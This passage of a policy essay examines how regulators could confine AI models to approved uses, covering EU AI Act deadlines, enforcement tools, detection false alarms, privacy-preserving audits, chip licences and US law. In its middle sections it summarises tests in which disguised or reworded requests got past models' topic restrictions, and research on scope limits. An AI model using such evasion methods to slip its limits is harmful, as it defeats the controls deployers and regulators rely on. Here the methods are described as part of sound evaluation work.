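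- Governments could instead make the original developer limit what others may change and build in safeguards. This puts the work on fewer and richer companies, but they cannot predict every modification. If their safeguards failed, a regulator might have no power to intervene directly, and fear of liability could make them too restrictive.
- Governments could leave the rules alone, clarify how existing liability law applies and publish voluntary guidance. This keeps regulation narrow but may not reduce the risks enough.

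Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for both original and downstream developers, and expect some duties on original developers to be necessary. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

Their proposals would not cover the hiring firm, because they leave out companies that use a model without modifying it. Limiting fine-tuning would not stop a customer from using an unmodified chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

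### Which duties apply now

The hiring firm does not yet have to do any of the work described above. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses on the Annex III list from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. The amending regulation took effect on July 27, six days before the original August 2026 deadline, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

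One reason was that the technical standards were late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). By then they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argued that the EU had only given itself more time. She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and the delay leaves most of them in place.

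Other parts of the Act already apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists eight bans that took effect in February 2025. The 2026 amendments added a ninth, which takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had duties that include informing downstream developers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access and imposing fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

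The first enforcement steps have concerned model developers. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on September 1 the Commission sent more than 30 AI companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories as the Act's first real test. No authority appears to have acted on a change of purpose, and the high-risk duties that such a case would rest on do not start for another year.

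Even then, the Act exempts most high-risk systems already in use before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines gave that date as August 2, 2026, when the hiring rules were originally due to start.

### Is the firm the right one to hold responsible?

Critics argue that Article 25 can put the heaviest duties on the company least able to meet them. The chatbot's supplier has engineers, training records and test results that the firm using it for hiring lacks. Yet the supplier doesn't have to help the firm if it has clearly excluded high-risk uses. The rule therefore gives suppliers a reason to forbid use in hiring even when their product might do it well, and some customers will miss the warning, as many StarLink growers did.

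The argument for placing these duties on the firm is that only the firm knows what it is using the chatbot for. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reasons that the user of a general-purpose system determines its specific use and therefore defines its intended purpose, so the user may take on the provider's duties. A supplier with millions of customers cannot prepare for every use they might make of its product. The firm using the chatbot can also decide not to rank applicants with it, which is the easiest precaution anyone in the supply chain can take.

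That reply justifies making the firm responsible for its decision to use the chatbot for hiring. It is a weaker reason to make the firm document how the model was trained, since the firm doesn't learn that by choosing a use. A supplier could give every customer the same documents and test results, which would cost much less than having each customer try to reconstruct them. Suppliers would object that this rewards customers for breaking their terms and exposes trade secrets. The draft guidelines reduce the problem by treating a supplier that markets its chatbot for everything as the provider, but the supplier still doesn't have to help a firm that ignores or overlooks a clear exclusion.

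## What enforcement would require

Under the EU AI Act, regulators mostly rely on a firm to report itself when it moves a chatbot into hiring. To enforce a use limit, a regulator would need evidence from someone other than the firm, and the means to act on it. The table lists eight parts of such an enforcement system, roughly in the order a regulator would need them.

| Part | Who does it | Main cost | What it misses |
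|---|---|---|---|
| Test of whether the uses can be separated | An independent laboratory, at the applicant's expense | Delay and testers' time | Tricks that nobody has found yet |
| Customer checks | The developer and every reseller | Paperwork | Lies, changed plans and borrowed accounts |
| Technical limits | The developer or downstream developer | Permitted requests that the model refuses | Disguised requests and retrained copies |
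| Detection method | The applicant supplies it and the regulator checks it | Building and updating it | Forbidden uses that look like permitted ones |
| Usage records and audits | The host, with an outside auditor | Staff, storage and lost privacy | Models that people run on their own computers |
| Incident reports | Everyone in the channel | Staff time and fear of blame | Harm that nobody notices or links to the model |
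| Cut-off or recall | The host, by choice or on a regulator's order | Honest customers may lose the service | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Liability or a bond | The developer and the deployer | Insurance, or money set aside | Harm too large for the firm to pay for |

### Can the uses be separated at all?

EPA approved StarLink without testing whether feed corn would stay out of food. Before approving an AI model for limited uses, a regulator could require the developer to give the restricted product to independent testers with a budget and a deadline. They would measure how much of the permitted work it still does well and how much of the forbidden work they can get it to do. The second result gives a first estimate of s, the share of the harm that occurs despite the limit. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the testers should also try retraining the model, because some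 users will do the same.

Some pairs of uses, such as repairing and exploiting software flaws, would probably fail this test, so a limit there has to depend on who the user is. Medicine looks easier to separate from other subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to train models without medical knowledge. They used a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases in a large collection of educational web pages, and kept the models from learning them. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects. The most thorough filtering left a model with about the same grasp of medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

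Further training on medical articles restored the models' medical ability, but it took about 13 times as much text as undoing "unlearning", which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. This resistance is useful for open-weight models, because the knowledge is also missing from any copy of the file. But these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a more capable model might learn some medicine from a textbook pasted into a request. The developer must also choose the limit before training starts, and would need a second model for hospitals. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a regulator could not easily use this method to permit one and forbid the other.

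### Customer checks that bind resellers

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes a simpler way to keep a model out of medicine, which is to vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for diagnosis. Structured access means letting people use a model without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. The developer needs to control modification as well as use, since a user who can retrain the model can remove the controls on use. Both are easier to control when the developer hosts the model. Besides logging requests and closing accounts, the developer can set quotas, give different customers access to different abilities of the model, and withdraw any that turn out to be dangerous.

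Shevlane considers releasing part of a model a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers published the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code that produced text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found replacement code online could use the complete chatbot, and the model was useless to everyone else.

Vetting works only if it reaches the company that uses the model. Most of the AI companies that PIRG tested did not ask how it planned to use their models, so a regulator could require every seller to record each customer's declared use and to make resellers do the same. If every request carried a unique identifier for the business using the model, the host could trace a suspicious request to that business even when it came through a reseller. A reseller that could not produce its records would lose access to the model. Inspectors could test the system by signing up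 as customers, as PIRG did.

These checks still rely on the customer's word. A tutoring company may describe its business truthfully when it signs up, then start offering counselling a year later, so the host also needs limits that work while the model is in use.

### Keeping a model to one subject

The easiest technical limit to add is an instruction. Shevlane describes a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that was supposed to discuss only mathematics. The app inserted a few sample exchanges before each user's question, including one in which the chatbot declined to name a presidential candidate.

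Instructions alone have performed badly in experiments. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) tried to confine small models to chosen tasks. In one experiment, they permitted either a group of language tasks or a group of mathematics and programming tasks, then tested the model on kinds of request that were not in its training. The ranges below cover both groups.

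| Method | Unfamiliar off-task requests refused | Permitted requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 28% to 42% | 10% to 16% |
| Training on sample answers and refusals | 28% to 52% | 0% to 1% |
| "Circuit breakers", which disrupt the model's internal processing of forbidden requests | 79% to 96% | 10% to 16% |
| A separate classifier that reads the model's internal signals | 91% to 93% | 4% to 19% |

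The last three methods refused at least 95% of off-task requests of the kinds used in training, but they were less reliable on unfamiliar requests. A regulator should therefore test a product with requests that its developer has not seen.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, wanted a limit that would hold against any wording of a request. They paired a general model with a much smaller "guide" model trained only on permitted text. The general model writes an answer y to a request x. The system then compares L(y|x), the probability that the general model gives to the answer, with G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same words without seeing the request. For an answer N tokens (words or parts of words) long, it releases the answer only if

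log₂[L(y|x) / G(y)] ≤ kN,

where k sets how strict the system is. An answer about geography looks very unlikely to a guide that has read only medicine, so the system rejects it. A cunning request may fool the general model, but the guide never reads it.

When medicine was the permitted subject, the best setting rejected 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of permitted ones. Emde and colleagues also calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the chance of producing a given forbidden answer, whatever the user types. Getting that limit down to one in 100,000 for every forbidden answer in their test collection meant wrongly rejecting 15% of permitted answers. It also lowered the system's score on a medical benchmark from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of one in 10 billion lowered it to 47.7%. The guarantee covers each answer separately, and a forbidden answer can be worded in countless ways, so the chance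 of getting one of those versions could be much higher. The guide is also too simple to tell good medical advice from bad.

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested larger models in 21 specialised roles, such as a bank's helper or a medical scheduler. They asked exam questions unrelated to the role, then had another model rewrite the questions to look relevant. These are some of the English results.

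| Model | Permitted requests wrongly refused | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 1.0% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 0.4% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

All five models are old, and current ones may do better. But many real limits are harder to enforce than those in the test. An exam question on world history is clearly outside a medical scheduler's job, whereas a request to renew a prescription closely resembles a request to change the dose.

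Adding a reminder of the rules after the user's question raised Llama's refusal rate for disguised questions from 4% to 85%, with little downside. The same reminder made Google's Gemma-3 (27B) refuse 63% of permitted requests, up from 26%, so a fix that works on one model can make another much less useful. Lei and colleagues also tested a human resources assistant built on Llama. It normally refused 69% of disguised questions, but only 3% when it had just answered another one, so testers need to try whole conversations.

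Developers are still improving these methods. *Steering to Say No* (2026) describes a way to adjust the internal signals of models that handle images and text, so that a company can choose which subjects its product refuses. The paper reports that this method balances missed and wrongful refusals better than competing methods do.

### A detection method and its false alarms

An applicant for a use-limited AI approval should supply a way to recognise its model inside other products and a way to detect forbidden uses, so that enforcement doesn't lack a test as it did with StarLink corn. Detecting forbidden uses is harder than recognising the model, partly because they may be rare.

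Suppose a hosted model receives 10 million requests a day and 0.1% of them, or 10,000, are out of scope. A filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the in-scope requests.

True alarms: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

False alarms: 9,990,000 × 0.01 = 99,900

Share of alarms that are right: 9,500 / 109,400 ≈ 9%

If a person needed one minute to check each alarm, the host would need about 228 people working eight-hour days to keep up. Most alarms would be wrong because out-of-scope requests are rare, not because the filter is especially bad. If 10% of requests were out of scope, 91% of the same filter's alarms would be right. At 0.1%, the host would have to cut wrongful flags from 1% to just under 0.1% for half the alarms to be right.

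Checking flagged requests with a second filter can reduce false alarms. If the second filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, 9,025 true alarms and 999 false ones would remain, so 90% of the alarms would be correct. Real filters are often trained on similar examples and make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response. Refusing a harmless request is a nuisance, but closing a hospital's account over one could hurt patients.

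The first filter also misses 500 forbidden requests a day. An auditor reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 59,000 for a 95% chance of finding a forbidden one. Planting test requests takes much less work. If an inspector sends 300 forbidden requests and the filter catches 285, its true catch rate for requests of that kind is probably between 92% and 97%. The inspector learns little about how well the filter catches kinds of request they did not think to test.

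### Why one request seldom reveals its use

A StarLink corn kernel contains the Cry9C protein regardless of its intended use, so finding one in a flour mill shows that the restriction has failed. A request to an AI model often contains nothing that reveals how the answer will be used. For example, a recruiter whose chatbot isn't approved to rank applicants can ask it how many years of experience each CV shows, then rank them in a spreadsheet. The host can see only requests that look like permitted data entry, not the ranking.

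An answer can be just as ambiguous. Emde and colleagues note that "Once a year" is a reasonable answer to a question about filing tax reports but a terrible one to a question about showering. Their guide model receives only the answer, so it might approve it in both cases.

A host can learn more from all of a customer's traffic than from a single request. Suppose a tutoring company sends 1,000 requests a day through the filter described above. The host should expect about 10 flags, all false alarms, if every request concerns schoolwork, and about 480 if half the traffic has turned into counselling. It can notice that difference without anyone reading a conversation. But errors can cluster. A biology course might set off a medical filter all day, so the host has to learn what is normal for each account. The total will also barely change if only one pupil in a thousand misuses the app.

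### Usage records and outside audits

A host needs to keep some records to enforce these limits, and those records could include things users would not want a stranger to read. The survey *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) found that many people willingly discuss sensitive matters with ChatGPT despite clear reservations about its privacy.

AI companies have developed ways to study usage without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's system is called Clio. As *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes it, a model first notes what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar requests and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Finally, a model checks the summary of each remaining group for identifying details and grades it from 1 to 5.

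These layers can fail together. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's own account, acknowledges that personal details might get through several stages, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a community without naming anyone. *CLIOPATRA* gives evidence that private information can still leak from such summaries.

Google's Urania provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the published results would be almost as likely with or without any one person's data. It does this by adding random noise. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found in *Urania* that the system resisted a simple privacy attack better than one modelled on Clio. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) used Urania to study what people ask Google's Nano Banana image tool to make, without viewing individual conversations or images.

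These systems suit a regulator that wants to know how much leakage there is. For example, an outside auditor could learn that 4% of a tutoring app's conversations concern mental health without reading any of them. Clio and Urania were designed to let analysts explore usage without deciding in advance what to look for, whereas an auditor would want to count the same categories every month. *SHIP* (2026) produces structured results of this kind with differential privacy.

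Privacy-preserving summaries are much less useful for catching an individual. A group of ten people asking for help with a poison would fall below Clio's threshold, and differential privacy is designed to hide whether any one person is in the data. To find a rare and dangerous user, the host has to keep records that identify people and let someone read the suspicious ones. A regulator could require this only for the few uses where a single successful misuse would do great harm, and accept summaries for the rest.

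The auditor should not depend on the host for its next contract, and it needs some access to the underlying records to check that the summaries are accurate. Otherwise the host would be judging its own compliance, much as StarLink's developer did when it reported to EPA.

### Incident reports, cut-off and chip licences

Private testers and campaigners found StarLink in taco shells and discovered that Kumma would hold sexual conversations. A reporting system should therefore accept evidence from outsiders and protect them from lawsuits when they test a product in good faith. Resellers and downstream developers should have to report problems too, since they often learn of them first. Lower penalties for prompt disclosure, like the reduction EPA gave Syngenta over Bt10, would give them a reason to report quickly.

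Once a report arrives, the host needs a range of responses, such as blocking one kind of request, suspending one customer, or shutting off the model completely. To avoid another complete shutdown like Anthropic's in June 2026, a regulator could require the host to rehearse the narrower responses before approval. It could also require the host to arrange a substitute for customers, such as hospitals, that cannot safely lose the service overnight.

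None of this applies to a model that people run on their own computers, so some researchers have looked at controls built into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes digital licences that each unlock a set amount of computing. A meter inside the chip would count the work, perhaps in clock cycles, and when the allowance ran out the chip would stop or slow down until its owner got another licence. A digital signature would prevent forgery, a device number would tie the licence to one chip, and a serial number would stop the owner from using it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its chips.

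However, the owner has physical possession of the chip and may tamper with the meter or with the part that slows the chip down. O'Gara and colleagues also list privacy, cost and the long lead time for new hardware as unsolved problems. The burden would at least fall on only a small share of chips, because high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023.

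The greater difficulty for use limits is that a chip can measure how much work it does but not what the work is for. A clock cycle used to write a business letter looks the same as one used to give medical advice. Chip licences could therefore limit who runs large models and how much they run them, and a government could refuse to renew a licence. But the licences could not restrict approved users to approved uses, and they would not cover a small open-weight model running on an ordinary laptop.

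### Liability and bonds

Liability for harm gives a company a reason to make the other parts of the system work. That reason is weak for a small company, which can go bankrupt without paying. A bond partly solves this because the company puts up the money, or pays an insurer to promise it, before it starts selling. ProdiGene, however, agreed to its bond only after its vaccine corn had leaked.

If an insurer charged 5% a year to back a company's bond, a $1 million bond would cost the company $50,000 a year. The insurer would charge more if it thought the company careless, so the company would have a reason to take precautions even without inspections. But the bond would pay out only after someone traced the harm to the company, and no bond that an ordinary company could afford would cover the damage from an attack on a power grid.

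### What US law would allow

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether American courts would accept a system of government approval for AI models. They support restricting dangerous models and think an approval system could be lawful, but they expect that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts are reluctant to let agencies claim major powers under old ones. They also expect that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The law should specify when a developer becomes entitled to an approval, so that a company whose model is refused knows its rights.

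The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is the most complicated obstacle. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software or a chatbot's answers are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people produce with a model but not the model's weights, because weights are instructions to a machine and people don't read them. If so, requiring a licence before release could count as a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it happens. Courts allow such licensing if the rules set clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government must justify a refusal. An unpublished test for who gets access would probably fail the requirement for clear standards.

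A rule that lets a model discuss tax but not medicine depends on the subject of the text, so a court might well treat it as regulating content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could show this for a rule against help with biological weapons. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from training two designated terrorist groups in conflict resolution, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. It would be harder to justify a rule that stops a chatbot approved for teaching algebra from offering counselling.

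Courts apply a less demanding test to rules that apply regardless of the text's subject, and requirements to keep records or identify customers might qualify. Courts have also often upheld rules about what software does, including a registration requirement for sellers of trading-advice programs. A legislature worried about hiring could regulate employers who use a chatbot to rank applicants, rather than the chatbot's output.

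### Privacy, small firms and power

The full system would be expensive, and many of its costs are fixed. If testing, records and audits cost $200,000 a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 10% for one that earns $2 million. Small companies might leave the market or rely on a large developer's approval. Shevlane suggests a shared hosting service that would run many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use what. A university laboratory would then not have to build its own controls, but one organisation would make a great many decisions.

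Shevlane takes seriously the objection that structured access gives AI companies too much power. He replies that publishing a model lets everyone use it but gives nobody a say over how others use it. Wide availability also doesn't necessarily help the weak. If handcuffs became cheap and common, police officers would still be the ones with legal authority to make arrests. Similarly, a worker can't install surveillance software to monitor the boss.

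That is a good answer to the claim that open release spreads power evenly, but it is less reassuring about the people who run the controls. A company that vets customers can exclude a rival, and a government with access to usage records can search them for its critics. Shevlane accepts that structured access needs outside governance, which could mean standards set by governments or independent bodies. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make abuse harder, but they would also slow the system down. When a host needs to cut off an attacker within minutes, the appeal would sometimes have to come afterward.

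How much control is justified depends mostly on the harm at stake. For a model that drafts letters, identity checks and stored conversations would probably do more harm than the misuse they prevent. A toy for small children justifies a question at sign-up, independent tests before sale and a quick way to suspend the maker, none of which requires anyone to listen to the child. Identity checks, stored records and human review are easier to justify for abilities such as breaking into computers, where one undetected user could harm thousands of people who never agreed to the risk.
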